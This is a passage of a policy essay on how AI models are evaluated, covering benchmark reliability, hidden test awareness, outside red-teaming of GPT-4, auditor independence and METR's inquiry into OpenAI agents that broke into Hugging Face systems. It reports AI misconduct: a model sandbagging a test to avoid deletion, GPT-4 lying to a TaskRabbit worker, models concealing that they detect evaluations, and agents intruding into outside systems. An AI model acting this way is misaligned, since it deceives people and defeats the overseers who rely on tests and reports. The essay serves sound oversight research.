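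The newest draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns how much a model improves what people can do. Evaluators can measure this by giving the same task to one group with the model and another without it. "SI" stands for superintelligence, the term a presidential order of September 2026 told federal agencies to use instead of AI (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). NIST is taking comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

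## Benchmarks as a measurement method

Under the Parliament's 2023 text, providers were to consider measurement methods, which for language models were mostly benchmarks. Researchers had published hundreds of these. A regulator could have required every provider to run the same named benchmarks and publish the results. Requiring a minimum score would have been much riskier, because a model's score on a fixed set of questions could change a great deal with details that no rule specified.

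### HELM and common conditions

The most systematic set of benchmarks at the time was HELM, which Stanford CRFM released in November 2022. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) counted 405 datasets in the major papers on language models. Yet the papers that introduced Google's T5 and one of Anthropic's early models had no datasets in common. Before HELM, the average model had results for only 17.9 per cent of the tests that Liang and colleagues considered central, and several models had no public results.

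Even developers who used the same dataset often used it differently. On HellaSwag, a test of picking the sensible ending for a short passage, some developers first trained their model on practice examples, while others gave theirs the questions without that training. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of which model is better at the task.

HELM put 30 models from 12 organisations through one procedure. Each model got the same questions in the same simple wording, with the same worked examples in front of them. There are 42 scenarios, meaning tasks in a particular setting, such as summarising English news stories. For 16 core scenarios the team tried to measure seven things:

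- accuracy;
- calibration;
- robustness, for example to typing errors;
- fairness, for example when a question is in a different dialect;
- bias;
- toxicity;
- efficiency.

"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM), published in 2022, set out to measure seven metrics, including accuracy and fairness, in each of 16 core scenarios. It measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations of metric and scenario. Another 26 scenarios test particular skills and risks, including reasoning, disinformation and the copying of copyrighted text. Before HELM, the 30 models it covers had been evaluated on an average of 17.9 per cent of the core scenarios. HELM raised that average to 96.0 per cent.

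Measuring robustness and bias revealed problems that a regulator looking only at accuracy would have missed. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, had the third-highest accuracy on questions about stories, 72.6 per cent, but fell to 38.9 per cent when the test included small disturbances such as typing errors. On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, the three most accurate models were the only ones whose bias in ambiguous cases matched broader social prejudices.

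Running HELM cost about $38,000 in fees for commercial models and used 19,500 hours of processor time for the open ones. It treated each model as a box that takes in text and returns text with probabilities, so the team did not need to see inside any of them. A duty to run a common set of tests was therefore practical and affordable in 2023, at least for what HELM covers. Its core scenarios were only in English, and it did not measure corrigibility or interpretability, two of the six qualities in the Parliament's clause.

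### One model, two scores

In June 2023, people noticed that Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, listed a much lower MMLU score for Meta's LLaMA 65B than Meta had published. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, covering 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law.

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the software that ran the exam. Meta had adapted the code of MMLU's creators, while the leaderboard used the Evaluation Harness, a program by EleutherAI. HELM had a third version. Hugging Face ran all three on the same models:

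| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness (January 2023 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |

With a pass mark of 0.5, LLaMA 65B would have passed under the original code and HELM but failed under the Harness. The ranking also changed, with Falcon 40B first under the Harness and third under the other two. GPT-NeoX did no better than guessing under the original code and HELM, but noticeably better under the Harness.

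The three programs worded the questions slightly differently. For instance, HELM and the Harness put "Question:" in front of each one, and the Harness left out the line naming the subject. The three programs also had different rules for deciding which answer the model had given.

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Suppose the exam asks which gas plants take in for photosynthesis, and the options are A. Oxygen, B. Carbon dioxide, C. Nitrogen and D. Hydrogen. These are invented probabilities for what the model writes next:

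| First token | Probability | Probability of the rest of the answer | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Plants" | 0.30 | – | – |
| B (correct) | 0.25 | "Carbon" 0.8, then "dioxide" 0.8 | 0.16 |
| A | 0.20 | "Oxygen" 0.9 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.08 | "Nitrogen" 0.9 | 0.072 |
| D | 0.05 | "Hydrogen" 0.9 | 0.045 |

The original code looks only at the four letters. B is the most probable of them, so the model gets the point.

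HELM takes the most probable of all tokens, which here is "Plants". The full answer might have been "Plants take in carbon dioxide", but the model gets no point because its answer did not begin with "B".

The Harness compared whole answers by multiplying the probabilities of their tokens. "A. Oxygen" comes to 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18, and "B. Carbon dioxide" to 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16. Oxygen scores higher, so the model again gets no point. This method tends to penalise long answers, since every extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1. An evaluator can correct for that by taking the geometric mean per token, which gives 0.42 for oxygen and 0.54 for carbon dioxide, so the model gets the point.

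None of these rules is obviously right. Hugging Face pointed out that looking only at the four letters may help weak models too much, since it rules out every other reply. The choice of rule also depends partly on the evaluator's access to the model. The four-letter rule and the Harness's both need the model's probabilities, which companies with closed models don't always reveal. An evaluator who can only send questions and read answers would have to use something like HELM's rule.

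Software faults can also change scores. *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user's post on the leaderboard's forum, reported that a fault in how the Harness split text into tokens had lowered the scores of LLaMA-based models by around 5 points on average. By the time Hugging Face published its explanation, volunteers had rewritten the Harness's version of MMLU to match the original.

### How much of a score is luck

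If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the usual estimate of how much the choice of questions could have shifted its score is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95 per cent of the time, the score on a sample will be within two standard errors of the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For a model that gets 70 per cent:

| Questions | Standard error | 95% range |
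|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 points | 61–79% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 67–73% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 69–71% |

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If ten of them are about the same passage, the true uncertainty is usually larger.

Sampling error can change whether a model passes a test. If the pass mark is 70 per cent, a model with a true level of 72 per cent would fail a 100-question test nearly three times in ten, and a 1,000-question test about 7 per cent of the time. The error can also favour a provider. A model with a true level of 68 per cent has roughly a 37 per cent chance of passing a 100-question test, and about a 75 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts with fresh questions each time. A rule with a pass mark therefore also needs a minimum number of questions and a limit on retakes.

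*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 16.0 per cent of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The standard error covers only the uncertainty that comes from sampling the questions. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so the standard error of LLaMA 65B's score is about 0.4 points, yet the choice of evaluation program changed that score by 15 points. A regulator could have received a score with a narrow margin of error and still not known whether the model passed.

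### Leaked questions

Most benchmarks are on the internet, and so is most of the text that developers use for training. If a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the questions, its score becomes:

measured score = c + (1 − c) × true score

A model that would score 60 per cent on unseen questions, but has memorised a quarter of the test, scores 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 70 per cent. Developers can cause this unintentionally, because they collect more text than anyone could read. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that they had limited understanding of how far such leakage had affected the 30 models they tested.

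A provider could also train a model on the test questions on purpose. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes "cheating" models that researchers trained on the test questions from all ten parts of HELM-lite, a smaller version of HELM, and then evaluated in the normal way. The researchers needed no inside help because the questions and answers were public. Reusing old questions adds to the problem, and 38.2 per cent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed drew on earlier benchmarks or human exams.

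One remedy is to keep the questions secret. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that are easy for people and hard for AI, report top scores only on unpublished tasks. That makes leakage much less likely, but outsiders can't check whether the questions are good. Secrecy is also hard to maintain when the model is closed, because the evaluator has to send the questions to the company's computers.

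The other remedy is to write new questions. In 2026 OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and the model scored 100 per cent. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI also built a version using flaws from the previous three months. This is a sensible precaution, but the new questions will also end up in training data, so someone will have to keep funding replacements.

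### Does the test measure what its name says?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe a trait such as extraversion directly and have to infer it from questionnaire answers. A model's "mathematical reasoning" and "safety" cannot be observed directly either. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), most AI researchers report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as a model's abilities.

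Bean and colleagues had 29 experts read the 445 papers to see how well benchmark designers handle this. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were of concepts with no agreed meaning. Tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend) often measured such concepts, for example "harmlessness". Only 53.4 per cent of the papers gave any evidence that their test measured what it claimed to, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

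One of the review's examples is AIME, an American mathematics competition. Contestants can't use calculators, so the question-setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model could do very well on AIME and still make mistakes with larger numbers, so its score would overstate how reliable its calculations are.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read the same paper in 46 cases, and their average kappa (agreement beyond chance) was 0.52, which is only moderate. This suggests that even experts often disagree about what counts as evidence of validity. The overall finding probably still holds, because the percentages are so far from what a regulator would want.

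A benchmark whose name poorly describes what it measures does more damage when the law requires it than when only researchers use it. Researchers can ignore a "safety" benchmark they doubt, but a provider that must pass it will train its models to do well on whatever it measures. The problem may be worse when another language model does the grading, as it did at least in part for 17.1 per cent of the reviewed benchmarks. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz judged that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

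### Prompts, memory and a 30-point gap

Scores also depend on how the evaluator presents the task. Liang and colleagues gave Meta's model OPT the HellaSwag questions in two formats. When each possible ending appeared in its own prompt, OPT scored 79.1 per cent, among the best results. When all the endings appeared in one prompt, as in a multiple-choice exam, it scored 30.2 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent. A regulator can't simply impose the best format on every model, because the format that suits one may not suit another.

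Later models are far more capable, but the problem remains. ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 test in the ARC series, puts a model into simple games without telling it the rules or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the test in two ways. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarise long histories.

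Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on the adapted setup and 70.3 per cent on the standard one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 and 49.8 per cent respectively. As with MMLU, the setup can reverse a ranking. ARC Prize's *Results* table, which lists one figure for each model, puts GPT-6.2 ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 100 to 97.7 per cent, but on the standard setup Fable leads by 81.2 to 70.3 per cent.

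Scores also depend on how long the model is allowed to think. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for an earlier version at six levels of reasoning effort. On the standard setup, scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent, and the lowest came from the "low" setting, not from "none". On the adapted setup, scores were at least 96.7 per cent at every level. A company that reports only its best run can therefore give a very different impression from an evaluator who uses the default settings.

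OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which setup is right. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, scored 7.8 per cent on the standard setup of the time. OpenAI objected that this setup discarded the model's reasoning and cut off its older history, although OpenAI trains its models to use both and sells them that way. ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without company-specific settings keeps the comparison fair. The Decoder noted that the neutrality of this approach was also disputed, since it may have relied on an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's models already had.

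Both sides have a point, and a regulator can use both setups. It needs a common setup to compare companies. To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, it needs the setup that gets the most out of the model, because customers and criminals will use that one. A regulator who had seen only the 7.8 per cent score would have badly underestimated GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize now reports both results with clear labels, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that ARC Prize published both for GPT-6 Astra on the day it launched.

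### Models that suspect a test

Everything so far assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. Car regulators learned not to rely on the same assumption about cars in 2015, when Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. US regulators said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

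A language model may notice that a situation looks artificial, as people do, without being programmed to recognise tests. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model may detect that it is being evaluated without mentioning this in its output. In the Institute's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article by the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports these figures. It also describes a model that worked out all the correct answers to a test and then deliberately submitted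 a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had instructed it to preserve itself.

Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, argues that this awareness weakens evaluations as evidence. A model that can deceive and detects that it is being tested may appear harmless in the test and act differently after release. Apollo Research expects the problem to become harder to detect, because more capable models should be better at hiding their awareness.

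The 96 per cent figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved better because it suspected a test, or how often it suspects one in ordinary use. If it suspected a test in nearly every conversation, its behaviour under test might be a fair guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. The dangerous case is a model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use and behaves differently in tests, and a good result on a behavioural benchmark does not show whether a model is doing this.

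Tests of ability are less affected by a model recognising the test, because recognising a chemistry exam doesn't enable it to answer questions beyond its ability. But a model can withhold correct answers, so a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge is weaker evidence than a high one. The EU has since added an on-road emissions test for cars. The nearest equivalent for AI is to study how a model behaves with real users, which requires the provider's records and raises privacy concerns.

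### The case for an imperfect common test

Despite these faults, shared benchmarks make models easier to compare than tests each provider chooses for itself, even if the provider explains its choice. Before HELM, providers more or less chose their own tests, and as a result people couldn't compare T5 with Anthropic's model at all. After the MMLU episode, Hugging Face still called open, standardised and reproducible benchmarks invaluable, and argued that without them nobody could compare results across models and papers.

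Hugging Face found the cause of the discrepancy because the questions and all three programs were public, so it could run them side by side. If Meta had used a private exam and private software, there would have been no discrepancy to notice. All three programs also ranked the four LLaMA models in the same order, from 65 billion parameters down to 7 billion. A crude common test can therefore separate a strong model from a weak one, even if it can't rank two similar models.

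A common test is not enough if companies run it differently. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Stanford CRFM complained that developers were still reporting MMLU scores from non-standard prompts, and cited a Google blog post on its Gemini Ultra model as an example. In response, CRFM ran the test itself with simple, standard prompts and published every prompt and response.

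A legal duty in 2023 could have copied that approach. It would have had to specify the questions, the prompts, the scoring rule and the software version, and to require the full record so that others could check the result. NIST's 2026 draft guidance covers much of this, but no official document did in 2023. Such a duty would have given the public comparable figures on accuracy, robustness and toxicity, and left a regulator to judge what was good enough by considering more than one figure. China has gone further and set pass marks for chatbots, so any of the errors above could lead to a wrong decision.

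Legislators would still have been unwise to name a particular test in the law. Hugging Face replaced the tests on its leaderboard in 2024, partly because models were close to human level on the old ones and partly because questions had leaked. Some models moved up or down by as many as 59 places, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, a model scored 100 per cent on it in November, and its organisers hope to launch a successor in early 2027. The AI Act entered into force more than three years after it was proposed, so a benchmark written into its articles would probably have been obsolete before any provider had to take it. The Parliament's idea of leaving the choice of methods to an office that could update its guidance was sounder, provided the office had staff who knew how to run the tests.

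## Outside testing of GPT-4 and the meaning of independence

When the Parliament asked for independent experts in June 2023, the best-known example of outside testing was GPT-4, which more than 50 outside experts had helped to examine before OpenAI released it in March. They found real problems, but OpenAI chose who took part, decided what they could use and reported the results in its own document.

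### How outsiders tested GPT-4

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month it finished training GPT-4, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Their fields included cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. They red-teamed early versions of the model, including one with few safety measures. OpenAI used their findings to retrain the model and to choose which automated tests to build.

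Experts on weapons compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines and found that it shortened research, in some cases by several hours, but its answers were often too vague to use or contained mistakes. Cybersecurity experts found that it could explain some weaknesses in short programs but was poor at exploiting them. OpenAI acknowledged that its group of experts leaned towards people with higher education and ties to English-speaking Western countries. It also thought its way of finding experts favoured risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

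The evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center, which is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested whether GPT-4 could, without human help, get money, copy itself to new computers and avoid being shut down. The team connected the model to a program that ran its commands and returned the results, so the model could work through a task step by step and delegate parts to copies of itself. The tasks included setting up another language model on a new server and hiring people online for small jobs.

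In one test, GPT-4 asked a worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. The team's leader, Beth Barnes, explained in a June 2023 interview (Barnes, in *Crash Testing GPT-4*) that a person had helped GPT-4 by acting as its browser and following its instructions, because the team had no good way to connect the model to the internet.

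The evaluators sometimes also picked the best of several options the model proposed, or corrected its factual errors. They could not fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. Fine-tuning can remove a habit of refusing or a repeated mistake, so it gives a better idea of what a determined user could achieve. The evaluators instead made corrections themselves to try to estimate what the model could do without those faults.

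The Alignment Research Center found the versions of GPT-4 it tested ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources. But it did not have access to the final version, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. OpenAI wrote that the Center would have to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge these abilities in the released model. OpenAI therefore released GPT-4 without an outside assessment of this risk that it considered reliable.

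The same team, which later became the independent organisation METR, published a fuller study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The team wrote in its summary, *ARC Evals new report*, that casual users were highly unlikely to get GPT-4 close to the danger threshold without fine-tuning. But it concluded that a developer's fine-tuning for unrelated purposes could significantly increase the relevant abilities. A reassuring result for an early version may therefore not apply to the public version.

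### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays

Legal tests of independence, including the EU's current one, usually look at ownership, employment and commercial ties. Those ties matter, but an evaluator with no shares in a company can still depend on it for the invitation to test, the fee, access to the model and permission to publish. Past employment is harder to judge, because in a new field many people learn to test models at the companies that make them. Barnes, for example, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind.

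Other industries have more experience with this problem. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 kinds of audit, from nursing homes to financial accounts, and reviewed research on what makes audits reliable. There is strong evidence that how auditors are paid affects their reliability. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors were more accurate when a common fund paid them than when the audited firm did. Studies of car inspections found that owners who can choose their inspector prefer lenient ones, so strict inspectors lose business.

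In a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before. Making auditors rotate between clients could reduce this leniency, but the evidence for rotation is mixed, because an auditor who stays longer also understands the client better. Losing that understanding would be a particular problem in AI, where a new auditor may need weeks to learn how a company trains and tests its models.

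Companies can also influence an audit by deciding what it covers. Pymetrics, which sold AI hiring tools, helped frame the questions in its own audit. HireVue, another hiring-software company, commissioned an audit, controlled its scope and required anyone reading the results to sign a confidentiality agreement. Raji and colleagues argue that when a company picks the auditor, pays for the audit and sets its limits, the audit may be no different in practice from an internal one. They suggest that a regulator or accreditation body choose auditors, or that a central fund pay them, with a public board to set standards and discipline those who break the rules.

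Most of this evidence comes from industries with many competing auditors, where a company that dislikes one can hire another. Few organisations can evaluate a leading AI model, which should give each of them more bargaining power. But evaluators know that as long as testing is voluntary, a company can refuse all outside testing.

### Why access matters

GPT-4's outside testers could mostly just use the model. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

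| Access | What the evaluator can use | Examples of what it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Benchmarks and hand-written attacks |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | The whole model, including its parameters (weights) and internal activity | Fine-tuning, stronger automated attacks, study of how the model works |
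| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and internal test results | Tracing faults to their source, finding gaps in the company's tests |

One weakness of black-box testing is that no number of harmless answers proves that a model is safe. Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 requests and gets no dangerous answers. The highest failure rate p that is still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, is given by:

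(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05

This gives a p of about 0.3 per cent. If users sent a million similar requests a day, the model could still give 3,000 dangerous answers. The calculation assumes that the evaluator's requests resemble those of real users, but an attacker will look for unusual ones.

White-box access makes it easier to find those unusual requests. Some attacks work by adding a string of apparent nonsense to a request. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^94 possible 20-token strings, far too many to try. An evaluator with the model's weights can narrow the search by calculating gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. An outsider can develop such an attack on an open model and then try it on a closed one. This worked against GPT-4, but when such an attack fails, the failure is weak evidence that the closed model is safe.

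Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model has learned but normally doesn't show. Researchers have found that training on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of a model's safety measures. Black-box testing also can't separate the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. A chatbot may refuse a request only because a filter blocked it, and anyone who stole the model's weights could run it without the filter.

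Outside-the-box access can show an evaluator which tests the company has already run, so the evaluator can use limited time on others. If the access includes the training data, the evaluator can also check whether test questions leaked into that data.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that deeper access isn't always necessary. It treats black-box access as the minimum and says it has advantages of its own: it works on any type of model, carries less risk than giving outsiders the weights, and produces evidence about the actual system rather than its paperwork. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, which is hard to accept for models that can recognise a test. White-box methods have limits too. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that techniques for interpreting a model's internal activity are still imperfect.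 Three of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from better access, although that doesn't weaken the technical argument.

### The companies' reasons for limiting access

Companies' most serious objection is about security. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and a competitor who copied them would save the cost of training. In late 2025, the British defence think tank RUSI held workshops where specialists, including staff from AI companies, helped draw up a matrix of the risks of different kinds of access. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) reflects contributions from 39 experts.

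This is a good reason not to send out copies of the weights, but evaluators don't need copies. Casper and colleagues suggest that evaluators could work at the company's offices, as international nuclear inspectors work on site, or run their analyses remotely on the company's computers. Remote access needs careful design, because some combinations of results would let an evaluator reconstruct parts of the model. Confidentiality contracts and penalties could bring the remaining risk close to the risk posed by the company's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit.

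A company wants to keep its methods secret, and an evaluator may want to do the same with its test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluations of closed models have to protect both.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies, though hosting evaluators takes computing power and engineers' time. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the companies' industry body, supports outside assessments "where appropriate", mainly to confirm claims about a model, add independent methods or supply missing expertise. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) likewise describes them as additional evidence for claims about abilities and safeguards. Checking claims is useful, but an evaluator who does only that will probably miss a danger the company has not considered.

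Access had not improved much by January 2026. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators often get limited model access, little information and little time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than food supply chains or company accounts. It accepts that many details are legitimately confidential, and argues that auditors should be allowed to examine them because the public can't.

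### Legal protection for testers

Many researchers test models without an invitation from the company that makes them. To find out whether a chatbot will help with a crime, a researcher has to ask it to, which may break the company's terms of use. The company could then close the researcher's account or even sue.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes two voluntary commitments for companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not take legal action over good-faith research in the public interest if the researcher followed established practice for disclosing security flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close accounts over such research. Longpre and colleagues consider it most important that the company not be the only judge of good faith, which Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time.

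That condition seems right, because a company has reason to doubt the good faith of someone who embarrasses it. A criminal could also claim to be a researcher, but an outside reviewer could check who is asking and why. The larger limitation is that these are only promises. A company can decline to make them, they don't bind a public prosecutor, and they give no access beyond what customers already have.

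### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. OpenAI let METR investigate the agents' behaviour, on terms that show how much outsiders' access had grown since 2023. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and received about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done, including the agents' unedited written reasoning.

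OpenAI had planned only a two-day visit and at first provided about 285 records. METR pointed out gaps in two successive drafts, and each time OpenAI invited the team back and supplied more data. METR thinks this greatly improved the report. But each extension was OpenAI's decision, and a less cooperative company could have stopped after the first visit.

The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked METR to add. The questions covered what the agents did and why, but not how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate. The investigators could not use the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search OpenAI's systems directly.

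METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. The records were far too long for three people to read, so the team relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. METR acknowledged that the model made mistakes and said it could not rule out deliberate deception. An evaluator may therefore need tools, as well as staff, that are independent of the developer.

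METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. For example, OpenAI let METR quote no more than 30 passages of the agents' original reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than 100. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. That statement is valuable because readers can learn whether the evaluator thinks a redaction matters, even if they can't see what it covers.

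In a footnote, METR also admitted that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, although METR stood by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have much less reason to worry about this.

METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on the LessWrong forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have the powers of the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Both views are reasonable, since OpenAI gave outsiders far more access than in 2023 but still controlled the scope. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR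 had not seen those findings beforehand, and its agreement did not cover checking them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow improvements in AI and proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies to verify the slowdown. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable.

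In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed two critics who doubted that this would work. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, warned that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle, expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question". The research on supplier audits supports Chiodo's worry about familiarity. But he also thinks that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and that access seems hard to get without spending time with the staff.

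Working inside a company might affect the test results. Researchers at the non-profit lab Transluce found that models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator using an employee's account could get slightly flattering results.

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It welcomed similar calls from company leaders, with links to posts by Amodei, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, and set out five conditions for making such evaluations credible. METR's terms a month earlier met some of them:

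| | METR at OpenAI | The letter's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | One organisation, by agreement with OpenAI | Several organisations with different expertise |
| Money | No fee, but free credits | No payment that depends on the findings, and no other significant business with the company |
| Access | Data that OpenAI supplied | Equivalent to that of senior staff who do similar work |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove most non-public information | Evaluator has full editorial control; redaction only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or privacy |
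| Protection | Worry about discouraging future invitations | Safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding |

The conditions on access and publication are demanding, but those on selection and payment are weaker than Raji and colleagues recommended, because a company could still choose its evaluators and pay them a fixed fee. The signatories acknowledged that the list was incomplete and wanted such conditions to be "standardized, codified, and enforced". Several of them run evaluation organisations, which would gain work and influence from the proposal.

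In an October article on the legal site Just Security, *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. Promises of this kind are voluntary. Apollo Research likewise says that several companies have voluntarily given evaluators access to models before release.

### Do companies act on the findings?

Even a well-informed and independent evaluation achieves little if the company ignores it. On 18 November 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three colleagues. They collected reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and looked for public evidence that companies or policymakers had responded.

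| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Separate findings about leading models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with a specific and proportionate company response | 25 |

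The other 154 significant findings, or 86 per cent, had no such response. A response counted only if the company publicly documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

Companies may have fixed some of the 86 per cent of serious problems counted as having no response. A developer that quietly fixed a fault, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. OpenAI's general statement in 2023 that experts' findings had helped it to make GPT-4 safer would not meet the standard either. But nobody outside a company can check whether a silent fix worked. The researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, correcting problems and verifying the corrections, as in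 food, drugs and aviation.

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by a sceptic, goes further and argues that outside evaluations are harmful because they shift the burden of proof from companies to others, who must show that a model is dangerous. This criticism fits a system in which a company may release anything that outsiders haven't proved unsafe, but not the one Barnes already wanted in 2023, in which companies would have to pass a safety evaluation before building much larger models and do more of the work of arguing that their models were safe. Evaluators would then check the company's case, and a missing or unconvincing one would count against the company.

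### How many evaluators there are, and who funds them

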